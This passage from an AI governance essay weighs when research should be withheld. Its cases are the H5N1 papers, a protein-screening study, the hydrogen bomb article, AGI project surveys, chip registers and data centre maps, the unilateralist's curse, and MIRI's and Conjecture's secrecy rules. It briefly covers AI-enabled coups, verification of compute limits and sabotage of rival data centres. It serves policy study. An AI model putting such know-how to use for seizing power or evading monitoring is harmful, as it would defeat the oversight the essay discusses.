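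The most sensitive material calls for stricter limits on access. Researchers could study a model through a monitored connection without being able to download its weights, which would have prevented the leak of Meta's Llama. Or they could submit an experiment to the company, whose staff would run it and send back only the results. The second method is safer but slower, and it lets the company see what its critics are looking for.

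### The bird flu papers

Biologists hurriedly tried selective sharing in 2011. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual laboratory stand-in for people in influenza research. The teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December the National Security Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work.

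The board also wanted responsible scientists and health officials to have the details. *Science* would cooperate only if the US government created a way to provide them, and officials tried to design one. They had to decide who qualified, who would hold the full papers and how to stop recipients from passing them on. American freedom-of-information law and export controls complicated the plan, and many of the people with the best claim to the data worked abroad. They included scientists in countries where H5N1 was already infecting poultry and occasionally people. These scientists wanted to check local samples for dangerous changes.

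In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together a small group, mostly influenza experts. They concluded that nobody could build such a system quickly enough to meet the public health need, and favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The American board then examined revised manuscripts, along with new information about the risks and benefits. In March it voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. The journals published them in May and June.

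Selective sharing was unlikely to work from the start. The officials had no existing institution to run it, and well over a hundred influenza laboratories around the world had a plausible claim to the data. The critical details were short enough to memorise. Fouchier had also described his results at a conference in September 2011, three months before the board made its recommendation, so some experts already knew part of the secret.

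The episode is weaker evidence that the information was safe to publish. The board changed its advice partly because the revised papers made the danger look smaller, and six of its 18 voting members still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper. If the information had been as dangerous as the board first feared, the lack of a workable system for sharing it would have been a reason to withhold it from everyone until there was such a system.

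### The protein paper

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether an order resembles the genetic code for something dangerous. In October 2025, *Science* published a study, led from Microsoft, in which Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues found that AI tools for designing proteins could produce altered versions of harmful proteins that the software often missed. They worked only on computers and did not make the proteins.

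Before publishing, the researchers told developers of the screening software about the weakness in confidence, and the developers improved the software. The updated tools caught an average of about 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to remain harmful. The published paper described the problem and the fix but left out the data and code that would be most useful for evading the checks.

The withheld material went to IBBIS, a biosecurity nonprofit based in Geneva. Researchers who want access tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. Reviewers judge whether the applicant and the purpose are legitimate, and successful applicants accept conditions on use. The material is divided into levels by how dangerous it is, so someone who needs only the least sensitive part does not receive the rest. *Science* accepted this arrangement, which Microsoft funded with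 an endowment, in place of the usual publication of all data.

This plan had several advantages over the H5N1 plan. The organisers settled it before publication, and a permanent organisation now runs it. A handful of software developers could protect the DNA companies that used their tools, so few people needed the details urgently. The sensitive files are also much larger than a short list of genetic changes, which makes them harder to pass on in conversation.

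IBBIS also develops screening software and took part in the study, so it has some stake in how others see the results. It is still a better gatekeeper than Microsoft would have been, because it has no AI products to protect. The main remaining risk is that the published paper reveals the idea. A competent team with similar tools could probably recreate much of the withheld data without ever applying for access, and vetting would not stop them. The restriction is most useful against people in Shevlane and Dafoe's middle zone, who could use the files but would struggle to produce them.

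AI developers could copy this arrangement for test results about biological misuse. They could publish how well a model performed and give the questions and answers to an outside body that vets applicants for access. GAO could have given its withheld prompts to a similar body.

### When the regulator's files become a target

Confidential reporting makes a secret less secure because it creates another copy. A regulator's copy may be especially attractive to spies because it puts several companies' secrets in one place. For example, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* asks developers to tell the AI Office about techniques that make training much more efficient and about scaling laws that suggest new ways of improving models. (A scaling law is a formula relating a model's performance to the resources used to train it.) Incident reports under the code must also include the inputs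 that led to the incident and any ways around the safeguards.

Hackers have stolen information from regulators. In 2016, according to American prosecutors, they broke into the filing system of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, took companies' unpublished financial results and traded on them. In January 2024, intruders got into a Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency system that held chemical plants' assessments of their own security weaknesses. The agency had encrypted the assessments and found no evidence that the intruders took them.

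One reply is that regulators could collect less. The short, plain description on California's incident form would be of little use to a thief, but it might also be too little for an official who has to decide whether other companies need a warning. The EU's form requires a full analysis of causes, which is far more useful to both. A regulator can reduce this conflict by leaving the most sensitive details with the developer and inspecting them there when it has a reason to. The copy that developers must keep for five years under SB 53 would make such inspections possible, but the Act would need to give someone the power to carry them out.

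Regulators can also secure what they collect. They can keep the most sensitive material on computers with no internet connection, limit who may open it, and delete it when they no longer need it. The EU's AI Act requires authorities to request only what is strictly necessary and to protect it with adequate security measures. But a public office probably could not resist the intelligence services that worry the developers, since RAND thought in 2024 that the companies themselves could not yet withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states.

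The objection is weaker for much of what a regulator needs. A list of accidents, a set of test scores or an account of who approved a release would embarrass a company if it leaked, but a foreign state could do little harm with it. Regulators rarely need model weights or complete training code. A company that refuses to disclose an accident because the regulator might lose its source code treats the two kinds of information as equally dangerous.

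### Checking a claim without seeing the secret

A regulator can sometimes check a claim about a secret without holding the secret itself. Illinois uses the simplest method, which is to send an auditor to the company and let only the conclusion out. Cryptography and special hardware can reduce the need to trust the auditor or the company.

A developer could commit itself to the text it redacts by publishing a hash, the short code that Anthropic used to commit itself to undisclosed software flaws. It would add random text to the complete document, so that nobody could test guesses about the redacted parts against the hash, and then publish the hash beside the redacted version. If the attorney general obtained the original three years later, anyone with the original and the hash could check that the company had not altered the document. The hash could not prove that the contents were true or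 that the redactions were justified.

A more ambitious example comes from arms control, where inspectors may want to confirm that an object is a genuine nuclear warhead, but its owner cannot let them learn the design. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a solution in *Nature*. The inspectors have one warhead they already accept as genuine. Neutrons pass through it to a set of detectors, and the pattern of counts would normally reveal what is inside.

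The owner therefore loads the detectors in secret with starting counts that cancel the pattern. Suppose the target total is 1,000 and the genuine warhead lets through 300 neutrons at one point and 700 at another. The owner loads 700 at the first point and 300 at the second. A genuine warhead brings both to about 1,000, so the inspectors see a flat result and learn nothing about the design. A fake that lets through 500 at each point gives 1,200 and 800. To deter the owner from loading false starting counts, the inspectors choose at random which set of detectors to use on the known warhead and which on the object being tested.

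For AI, an auditor could bring a secret set of test questions and the developer a secret model. A sealed computer, which neither could open during the test, would run the model on the questions and release only the score. The auditor would never hold the weights, and the developer could not train the model on the questions beforehand. Such a system could check compliance with an agreed limit on pretraining scores, like the one Jakub Pachocki proposed. Both sides would have to trust the hardware, and the auditor would need proof that the model tested was the one the developer used.

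Zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical method, can show that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model's weights, and they require much less trust in hardware. They need far more computing than running the model does, so they are impractical for routine tests of the largest models.

These techniques work for claims precise enough for a machine to check, such as that a score is below a limit or that a document has not changed. A person had to read Anthropic's staff survey to recognize that it was weak evidence, which a sealed computer could not have done for METR.

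## When collected facts about AI development become a risk

METR needed Anthropic's cooperation to read the company's internal evidence. Many governance researchers instead work from company websites, academic papers, building permits and satellite images, which anyone can look up. The misuse argument applies to what these researchers publish only if a collection of facts can do harm that the separate facts could not.

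Facts that are harmless one by one may become useful to a hostile actor once someone has collected and ordered them, a possibility called aggregation risk. A collection saves the reader the work of searching and can support conclusions that no single fact supports. For example, one paper might thank a navy office for funding, a university page might give the laboratory's address, and an online profile might name its engineers. Someone who sees all three knows whom to approach about military research. A collection also allows comparison, since picking out the least protected of 72 laboratories requires knowing something about all of them.

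Suppose a plan needs five facts, and a hostile actor working alone has an 80% chance of finding each one and recognising that it is correct. The chance of having all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A reliable collection of the facts would raise that to nearly 100%, although it would add only 20 percentage points to the chance of having any one fact. An intelligence service with a 99% chance of finding each fact would already have all five about 95% of the time, so it would gain little from the collection. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why a researcher who checks a table entry by entry can underestimate the effect of the whole table.

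### The hydrogen bomb article

The best-known dispute over aggregation risk concerned nuclear weapons. In 1978 *The Progressive*, a left-wing American monthly, commissioned the freelance journalist Howard Morland to write about secrecy in nuclear weapons production. Morland had an economics degree, five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry, and no security clearance. He spent six months reading, visiting weapons plants and interviewing government employees, usually after telling them who he was and what he wanted. From this he worked out the general design of a hydrogen bomb. He and his editor hoped that a better-informed public debate would help bring about disarmament.

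The editors sent a final draft to the Department of Energy in March 1979, and the department asked a federal court to stop publication. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it, even if they have never seen a classified document. Judge Robert Warren temporarily banned the article on 9 March and issued a longer injunction on 28 March. He feared that a mistaken ruling against the government could lead to nuclear annihilation, which would make the right to publish worthless.

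The two sides disagreed about whether the article contained anything new. According to affidavits that the magazine printed in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, the basic idea of the bomb took up only eleven lines of the manuscript. The scientists who signed one of them thought an independent panel might well conclude that many competent scientists, in America or abroad, could work out the idea from public documents and general knowledge of physics. The government replied that the article contained sensitive information that was not public. Both sides could have been right, because each of Morland's facts might have been public while the eleven-line conclusion was not. Another country could copy those lines far more easily than repeat six months of reporting.

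Relatively few countries could have used the conclusion, because a hydrogen bomb needs an atomic bomb to set it off. Warren said he would think long and hard before giving the hydrogen bomb to Idi Amin, then the dictator of Uganda, but Amin had no atomic bomb and so could not have used Morland's design. The article was more likely to save time for a country that already had atomic bombs and wanted something more powerful.

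The magazine turned down two milder measures. According to *The H-Bomb Case*, the government offered to rewrite the article without the secret parts. The newspaper report *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* describes Warren's proposal that a panel of media and science experts negotiate with the government over what to delete. The editors rejected it because they considered press freedom non-negotiable. A redacted article could still have criticised nuclear secrecy, but publishing it would have meant accepting the government's right to decide what critics may print.

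The lawsuit itself gave information away. Scientists at Argonne, a government laboratory, pointed out that officials had tacitly confirmed Morland's design by arguing so hard against its publication. Nobody could have learned from open sources that the design was substantially correct. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union then found a detailed weapons report in the library at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory, where a declassification error had put it on the shelves. *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, records the magazine's argument that the secret was out and that the injunction could no longer keep it from other countries. Warren disagreed, reasoning that a clerical mistake had not made the report public.

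Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer, also collected facts about nuclear weapons, as a hobby. He had run a competition to design a hydrogen bomb, which the first entrant whose design the Department of Energy classified would win, so he was using official secrecy to test whether a design was any good. He described what he had worked out from public sources in a letter to a senator, which a Wisconsin newspaper published on 16 September. The government then abandoned its case, and *The Progressive* printed Morland's article in November, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The ban had lasted six months and nineteen days.

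No higher court ruled on whether the article was safe to publish. The government gave up because similar information had appeared elsewhere, so the case is good evidence that the information could not be kept secret, but not that it was harmless. Researchers often defend their work by saying that all their sources were public. The case weakens that defence, because Morland's article would hardly have been worth printing if he had added nothing to his sources.

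### The surveys of AGI projects

Morland wanted to know how a weapon worked, whereas governance researchers more often collect facts about who is building AI, where, and how carefully. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, has twice tried to list every active project to build AGI. It defines AGI as AI that can reason across a wide range of domains, which is broader than Kokotajlo's definition. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) identified 45 projects. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) identified 72, across 37 countries.

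Both surveys used only openly published information. For the second, Fitzgerald and colleagues read journals and conference proceedings and searched Google, the business database Crunchbase and the code-sharing site GitHub. They classified each project by seven attributes. An appendix has an entry for each project, usually with its leader's name and the evidence for each classification. The table lists five of the attributes with possible uses of each. Some projects stated more than one goal.

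| Attribute | Finding in 2020 | Use to policymakers | Possible use to a hostile actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 32 projects based in the US, 5 in China | Deciding which countries an agreement must include | Choosing where to look for staff or documents |
| Size | 4 large, 30 small | Directing rules at the largest projects | Finding teams too small to have security staff |
| Military connections | 9 identified, 2 ruled out, 61 undetermined | Judging whether a military race has begun | Choosing targets for spying |
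| Stated goals | 38 to benefit humanity, 26 to advance knowledge | Judging whether projects might cooperate | Very little |
| Attention to safety | 18 active, 12 moderate, 4 dismissive, 38 unclear | Seeing where safety rules are most needed | Finding careless partners |

The survey's main text mentions that someone might use AGI maliciously and briefly covers the debate about publishing code, but it does not discuss whether a hostile actor could misuse the survey itself. The six premises of the argument for secrecy can be used to examine that question.

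Some hostile actors would probably want such a table, perhaps a foreign intelligence service looking for recruits or an extremist who wanted to threaten AI researchers. But they could have found the most important entries without it. The four projects that Fitzgerald and colleagues classed as large were DeepMind, OpenAI and two Swiss brain research projects, none of them obscure. The 2020 survey mainly added projects that few people had heard of. Of the 39 it added, 37 were in the two smallest size categories, meaning about 15 full-time staff or fewer.

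Repeating the search would take some effort. Fitzgerald and colleagues collected most of their data between June and September 2020, and they found that the first survey had missed 25 of the 70 projects now known to have been active in 2017. A hostile actor who tried the same search would probably miss many too. But most of the missing projects were small, and a spy looking for advanced technology would lose little by overlooking them.

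The list of military connections looks the most sensitive, and it does combine scattered information, since Fitzgerald and colleagues found some of the links in the acknowledgements of scientific papers. But they counted any connection, however slight, including funding for basic research and work unrelated to AGI. Six of the nine projects were at universities, so an intelligence service that used the list to look for secret weapons programmes would mostly find academic research on how minds work.

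Entries for the smallest projects deserve more care because some appear to be one person's hobby. Such a project's location may reveal roughly where its founder lives, and the founder will have no security staff. The 2020 survey was less intrusive than the first because it relied more on official addresses and less on where team members lived.

Keeping the table secret would delay a capable state by a few months at most. It might stop a less patient extremist, though they could target a well-known company instead. So in the earlier model, both the attackers' gain from publication (a) and the share of it that secrecy prevents (s) are low.

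Policymakers would lose more, because much earlier writing on AGI assumed that projects were racing one another, and the survey let people check this. It found no large government project, and American organisations took part in six of the nine projects with a Chinese connection. A government that wrongly believed its rival had a big military AGI programme might start one of its own, so evidence against that belief is valuable. The survey's evidence was limited, since open sources cannot rule out a secret programme. Fitzgerald and colleagues searched mainly in English and treated their count of 72 projects as a lower bound. They also left out projects that did only deep learning, the technique behind today's leading models, unless those projects said they were trying to build AGI.

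As a milder measure, Fitzgerald and colleagues could have published the totals and given the appendix only to officials and vetted researchers. That would have protected the founders of small projects while preserving most of the value for policy. But classifying a project takes judgement, and Fitzgerald and colleagues invited readers to query the data themselves. They corrected six classifications from the 2017 survey, and readers of that survey suggested projects to add. Readers who had only the totals would have found errors much harder to notice.

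Finally, the researchers had to judge the danger of their own work and stood to gain from publishing it, so their bias is more likely than a company's to favour openness. In this case, a neutral judge would probably have reached the same decision, perhaps with fewer details about people working alone.

### Continuous monitoring by governments

A survey starts to go out of date as soon as it is finished. Thirteen of the 70 projects active in 2017 were inactive by 2020. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposed that governments measure AI continuously instead. Clark had by then moved from OpenAI to Anthropic.

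Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to test AI systems already in use for bias and other faults, and to follow research through publications, standard tests and open-source data. They also wanted governments to monitor who controlled the talent, data and computing power. Officials who repeated these measurements could notice changes early. For example, if offensive hacking tools were developing much faster than defensive ones, a government could try to correct the balance. Without such monitoring, Whittlestone and Clark predicted, companies would release harmful products that governments could not assess, and officials would be caught by surprise and write laws in a hurry. They also expected private companies to fund measurement schemes that served their own interests.

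Naming faulty products can lead to repairs. In 2018 the Gender Shades project found that image recognition systems from several companies worked less well for some people, depending on gender and skin type. IBM responded by updating its systems. A report that gave only an industry average would have put less pressure on any one company.

Whittlestone and Clark expected governments to see no more of a company's products than an ordinary customer could, and did not ask for trade secrets. A foreign state could therefore collect most of the same information. The combined datasets would stay within government, except where outsiders needed access. A published finding that attackers were ahead of defenders might encourage some attackers, but they would not learn from it how to attack anything.

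One of their suggested pilot projects, competitions to find vulnerabilities in widely used computer vision systems, carries more risk. The competitions would reveal new weaknesses in products that people rely on, so the organisers would need to treat these as software flaws and let the makers repair them before publication. The organisers could also wait until then to publish the number of flaws found in each product, because attackers could use a high number to decide where to look.

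### Collections of incidents

Records of accidents and misuse are harder to publish safely than lists of projects, because each entry describes something that went wrong. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, wanted governments to collect such records and link them to information about how people use AI. They compared this to how the US Food and Drug Administration monitors medicines. The agency combines data on a drug's effects across the population with individual doctors' observations, and it can then change the warning label or take the drug off the market. They also noted that accident investigations had sharply reduced transport deaths, though only in high-income countries.

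Stein and colleagues recognized this danger in their own proposal, and listed the possibility that information about incidents and misuse "could strategically inform malign actors" among the challenges for governments. They thought this called for coordinated ways of sharing the information, not for collecting less of it. Their first recommendation was that governments make incident monitoring a priority.

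A criminal can learn from one report of a fraud that a method exists, but with several hundred reports, sorted by method, product and outcome, he can learn which methods usually work and which companies are slow to notice. Defenders need the same comparison to decide what to repair first. Collecting the reports therefore helps both attackers and defenders, and which side gains more depends on who can act sooner.

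Linking incidents to data on use increases the risk further. Stein and colleagues suggested that such data might reveal that part of a country's critical infrastructure relied too heavily on AI for a particular task, so that operators could reduce their dependence. Until they did, anyone who saw the finding could also learn where a single failure could do great damage. Operators and regulators would need to know at once, but few others could do anything useful with the details.

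The risk also depends on where the records come from. Several civil society groups already publish databases of AI incidents compiled from public channels. A criminal who reads one saves time but learns little that he could not have found in the news. A database built from the confidential reports that California and the European Union require could contain methods and failures that no outsider knew about, and he would learn much more if those were published.

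Stein and colleagues wrote that an incident system usually aims for either learning or accountability. To hold a company accountable, people need to know its name, what harm occurred and how it responded. Other developers need to know the technical cause to learn from the failure, but an attacker would want to know it too. A government could usually publish the facts needed for accountability soon after the incident and share the technical cause only with developers until they had repaired similar weaknesses. Even naming the company may be risky for a short time if its systems remain open to the same attack.

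### Registers of AI chips

Training the most advanced models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and chips are much easier to count than ideas or software. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments may eventually decide AI has become too dangerous and want to halt or slow its development, which would require knowing where the chips are.

Peter Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a plan in which countries ban AI training that uses more than a set amount of computing. They would move all chip clusters above a certain size into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and let other countries verify their compliance. Voluntary reporting would not be enough, because an owner who intended to break the ban would not report. The plan is therefore a strong argument for compulsory reporting, at least for people who think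 governments may need the option to halt such training.

Barnett also gives reasons to start early. Most AI computing power is now in relatively few large data centres, and a small number of factories make nearly all the best chips. This could change. Smuggled chips leave no records, governments that expect a ban might stockpile chips, and armed forces may refuse to reveal what their own data centres contain. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips needed. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

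At the lower rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3,700 three years from now, if it lasted as long. At the higher rate, a single chip would be more than enough. The true figure is probably between these, and it greatly affects aggregation risk. A data centre with 100,000 chips is hard to hide, so listing it reveals little. A register that also covered clusters of a few thousand chips would include many in ordinary buildings that outsiders didn't know about. As algorithms improved, the register would need more detail to stay useful, which would also make it more valuable to a thief or saboteur.

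For most regulation, officials could deal with much of this risk by keeping the register confidential and publishing only totals for each country or large company. That would not be enough for the international agreement Barnett has in mind, because each country would have to convince its rivals that it was not hiding chips. Those rivals are also the states most able to attack the sites. Barnett mentions the threat of force as one way to deal with a few countries that refuse to cooperate, and a state would need much the same information to carry out that threat as an inspector would need.

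Technology might reduce how much each side has to reveal. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that could give reliable evidence of where they are, how many of them work together and how much computing a training run has used. An exporter could use the evidence of location to show that chips had not gone to a prohibited buyer. The chip might only have to confirm its country and owner, without identifying the building.

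O'Gara and colleagues warn that carelessly designed chips that report on AI development could help governments spy on citizens or expose companies' trade secrets. They want limits on who may see the information and what they may do with it. They also acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to protect such chips fully against tampering by a determined state. Until that changes, a country that relied on the chips' reports could miss a violation. If it also demanded inspections, it would be asking its rival to open the sites the rival most wanted to hide.

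### Maps of data centres

Researchers have already located many of the largest AI data centres. Epoch AI, for instance, estimates their size and computing capacity from satellite images, permits and company statements. These estimates are part of the evidence that computing power is concentrated enough for governments to track.

The same maps could help someone who wanted to stop a rival's AI project by force. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states would threaten to sabotage one another's dangerous AI projects to deter attempts at dominance, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, with physical attacks on data centres. If they are right, the location of a large data centre matters to militaries as well as to local planners.

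Major states have their own satellites and spies, so a public map of data centres would probably add little to what they know. A terrorist group has neither and would gain more. But the largest data centres use as much electricity as a city, and their neighbours and local newspapers know where they are, so a group that wanted to attack one could find it without a researcher's help.

Some details could be more dangerous than a site's location, such as which company trains its best model there, when a new building will start operating, and which equipment the site cannot run without. Residents worried about their electricity bills and officials planning the grid need to know the approximate location, power use and opening date, but not the names of the guards or the layout of the backup power system. A map can leave these last two out and still serve nearly everyone with a legitimate use for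 it.

Public estimates of computing power may raise or lower the risk of sabotage. A government has less reason to attack if the estimates show that its rival has less computing power than it feared, but it might attack sooner if they confirm its fears. Hiding the computing sites would not remove the danger of an attack driven by fear, because a government that cannot see what its rival is building may assume the worst.

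### The features that matter most

The table compares these collections by four features that make a collection more useful to a hostile actor. The entries are rough judgements about typical cases.

| Collection | Level of detail | How current | Weak points named | Facts not otherwise public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2020 AGI survey | One entry per project | Fixed in 2020 | Few | Almost none |
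| Monitoring as Whittlestone and Clark proposed | Mostly trends and test results | Continuous | Some | Few |
| Incidents compiled from news reports | Varies | Recent | Some | Almost none |
| Incidents compiled from confidential reports | High | Recent | Many | Many |
| A register of AI chips | Every large cluster | Continuous | Mainly locations | Many, especially smaller and military sites |
| A map of the largest data centres | One entry per site | Regular updates | Few, if it leaves out equipment and security | Few |

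Detail helps a hostile actor because he has to act against a particular person, building or system. Policymakers can often work from totals, so removing details tends to hinder him more than them. The main exception is when the public needs a name to hold someone responsible.

The timing of publication matters most for weaknesses that someone can repair. Naming a weak point saves an attacker the trouble of looking for it, so the people who can repair it should usually hear first. Delaying an incident report by a few weeks may remove most of the danger, whereas delaying the 2020 survey by a year would have achieved very little, because most of the projects would still have existed.

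Facts that are not otherwise public deserve the most weight, because a capable adversary can usually rebuild a collection that lacks them. A researcher can produce such a fact without receiving any confidential information, as Morland may have done when he drew his conclusion from scattered sources. Researchers therefore have to ask whether their conclusions are already public, as well as their sources.

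A collection of facts about AI is usually dangerous only when it combines several of these features. A current list of unrepaired weaknesses, with names and details that only insiders knew, would be far more useful to an attacker than a detailed list of well-known companies or a detailed account of a weakness that everyone repaired years ago.

Improving a survey can also make it more sensitive. Fitzgerald and colleagues suggested that future researchers interview people who work on AGI and assess which projects are most capable of building it. The interviews might uncover projects that are still secret, and the assessment would help governments see where the danger was greatest. But it would also show a thief which laboratory was most worth robbing, so these researchers would have a reason, which Fitzgerald and colleagues lacked for their 2020 survey, to withhold some entries.

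## How governance researchers decide what to withhold

A researcher can leave a laboratory's address out of a table and still publish the table, but an idea is harder to leave out because it may be the whole point of the paper. Governance researchers write about why states race, how oversight of AI could fail, and how someone might abuse control of powerful systems. Such arguments can do harm even without names, places or technical details.

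### Ideas about races and power

A researcher might write that the first country to build a certain kind of AI will gain a lasting military advantage. An official who reads this may ask for a bigger AI programme. A rival government may then start its own, and both may neglect safety to save time. This could happen whether or not the claim is true, and the researcher often cannot be sure that it is.

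Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), thought that talk of a race carried its own risks, in addition to those of an actual race. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, in *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), likewise count harmful narratives, such as "arms race" rhetoric, among the risks of publishing research.

Researchers who warn against describing AI development as a race have to discuss the idea of a race themselves. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh published their warning openly, and suggested ways of describing AI development that would encourage cooperation. Careful wording is a milder measure than withholding a paper. For instance, a researcher who finds that two countries are close in AI development can add that an accident would harm both. But if one country really is about to gain a dangerous lead, a report that plays this down leaves other governments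 unprepared.

The problem is sharper for research on how someone could seize power. In April 2025 the research organisation Forethought published *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Anyone who tries to take over a country today depends on many soldiers and officials, who can refuse to help. *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that advanced AI could make a small group less dependent on such help, and it makes recommendations to AI developers and governments.

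The report might give the idea to someone who had not thought of it, which would make it an idea hazard. But very few people control AI systems powerful enough for such a plan, and they are well placed to think of it themselves. Most other readers could do nothing with it. Prevention depends on many people, including employees who have to recognise a suspicious instruction and legislators who have to pass rules before anyone wants to break them. Neither group is likely to act if it has never heard of the danger, so publishing at this level of generality seems right.

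The balance between publishing and withholding would change if a paper ranked the weaknesses in a particular government's safeguards. A researcher would normally show such a paper only to the people who could repair them. But those people already hold power, and one of them might be the person the safeguards are meant to stop. Telling several institutions that watch one another, such as a court and a parliamentary committee that includes the opposition, would be safer than telling one ministry.

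### The unilateralist's curse

When several people know the same thing and any of them can publish it, the person least worried about publishing it decides for everyone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. It resembles an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the value of the prize.

Suppose ten researchers have independently written the same dangerous paper, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is 65%. With twenty researchers it would be 88%, even if none of them is reckless.

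Giving every reviewer a veto creates the opposite problem, because a single mistaken objection is enough to suppress harmless work. If each of ten independent reviewers has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a harmless paper dangerous, at least one will object about 65% of the time.

Rules between these extremes do much better. The table assumes ten people who each judge wrongly 10% of the time, independently of the others.

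| Number who must favour publication | Chance of publishing a dangerous paper | Chance of suppressing a harmless one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | Under 0.1% |
| 3 | 7% | Under 0.1% |
| 6 | Under 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 8 | Under 0.1% | 7% |
| 10 | Under 0.1% | 65% |

A majority is almost never wrong in this example, but only because the ten people make their mistakes independently. Researchers who trained together and read the same papers will often make the same mistakes. If all ten always agreed, every rule in the table would fail 10% of the time, as often as one person deciding alone.

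A simple majority vote also treats wrongly publishing a paper and wrongly withholding it as equally bad. Because a group can publish a withheld paper later but cannot recall a published one, it has a reason to require more than a simple majority to publish when the possible harm is very large. That reason is weaker when the paper is a warning, which may be useless by the time the group changes its mind.

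The replications of GPT-2 had the same structure. Several groups held back until two students at Brown University released their version, which made the decision for everyone else. The students may well have been right that it was safe. The unilateralist's curse makes a mistaken release more likely, but does not prove that any particular release was one.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommended that when several people could each publish the same finding, each should give weight to what the others think, for instance by talking to them first or by following a majority. If nine people have had the same paper for a year and kept quiet, their silence is some evidence that publishing is unwise. But a researcher who consults nine colleagues may be telling them the secret. It may be enough to describe only the kind of result.

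The online post *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* goes further, proposing that people worried about AI should not pass on information that someone else considers hazardous, even if they disagree. ("Exfohazardous" information endangers people other than the one who learns it.) Others can then safely confide in anyone who follows the norm. In a circle of ten people, however, the norm comes close to giving each of them a veto over sharing. A footnote in the discussion adds that someone may hear a secret, half-consciously use it to reach the same discovery, and then sincerely believe that they found it independently and are free to share it.

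### MIRI and Conjecture

Two technical AI safety organisations have published their rules for withholding research, and governance researchers face many of the same choices.

The first is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Peter Barnett works. AI researchers routinely post their papers online, but in November 2018 MIRI made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) said that results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific expected benefit to safety. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction to potentially dangerous research it had seen.

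MIRI was more worried about speeding up AI in general than about terrorists. It was looking for basic concepts that would help people build AI systems that do what their designers intend, but it could not tell what else those concepts might make possible. MIRI thought a discovery like interval arithmetic, a way of calculating that tracks rounding errors, would be safe to share because it makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. But MIRI thought it could take many years to learn whether it had found something like that or something like probability theory, which was central to how people discovered modern machine learning.

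It also had reasons unrelated to danger. Explaining half-finished ideas took time, and few outsiders found them useful. Researchers reported that they thought more freely at closed retreats, where they could have an idea first and consider its risks afterwards. This is only their impression, but it describes a real drawback of openness that the six premises leave out, which is that someone who expects to publish everything may avoid thinking about anything that might be hazardous.

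MIRI expected to lose feedback from outside scientists, chances to try out new colleagues, and some donors who could no longer judge its work. It called these losses substantial but thought its research would go faster overall.

Two years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* reported that the undisclosed research its leaders had been most excited about had "largely failed". Nate Soares, the executive director, was unsure whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. He did not name secrecy as a cause, and outsiders cannot tell whether it contributed. Ambitious research often fails even when it is shared openly, but secrecy kept this theory from people who might have found a flaw in it.

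The expected trouble with donors was not obvious in 2020. MIRI had received about $6.4 million by December and held no formal fundraiser that winter. But about two thirds of the money came from one foundation, Open Philanthropy, so the total is weak evidence about whether small donors would support work they could not see.

In 2023 MIRI changed its strategy again. The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* puts policy and public communication ahead of research, and aims for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. MIRI also began to favour technical governance research, such as Barnett's published plan for tracking chips. Publishing such plans is consistent with withholding technical discoveries, because a discovery may help someone build AI even if it persuades nobody, while a treaty proposal achieves nothing until governments hear it.

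A policy of secrecy can also confuse people about what an organisation is hiding. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a reader asked for at least an outline of any projects too dangerous to describe, with their general type, the hours spent on them and any effects. A MIRI employee replied that the reader had somewhat overestimated how much MIRI withheld for fear of speeding up AI, and that this fear was not why it published no complete list of outputs and budgets. Such an outline would have cleared up the confusion, probably without revealing a dangerous idea.

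The second organisation is Conjecture, an AI company led by Connor Leahy, who as a student had decided against releasing his copy of GPT-2. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) sorts projects into three levels:

- **Secret:** only people on a written list may know.
- **Private:** members of certain groups may know, such as the staff of another safety organisation.
- **Public:** anyone may know.

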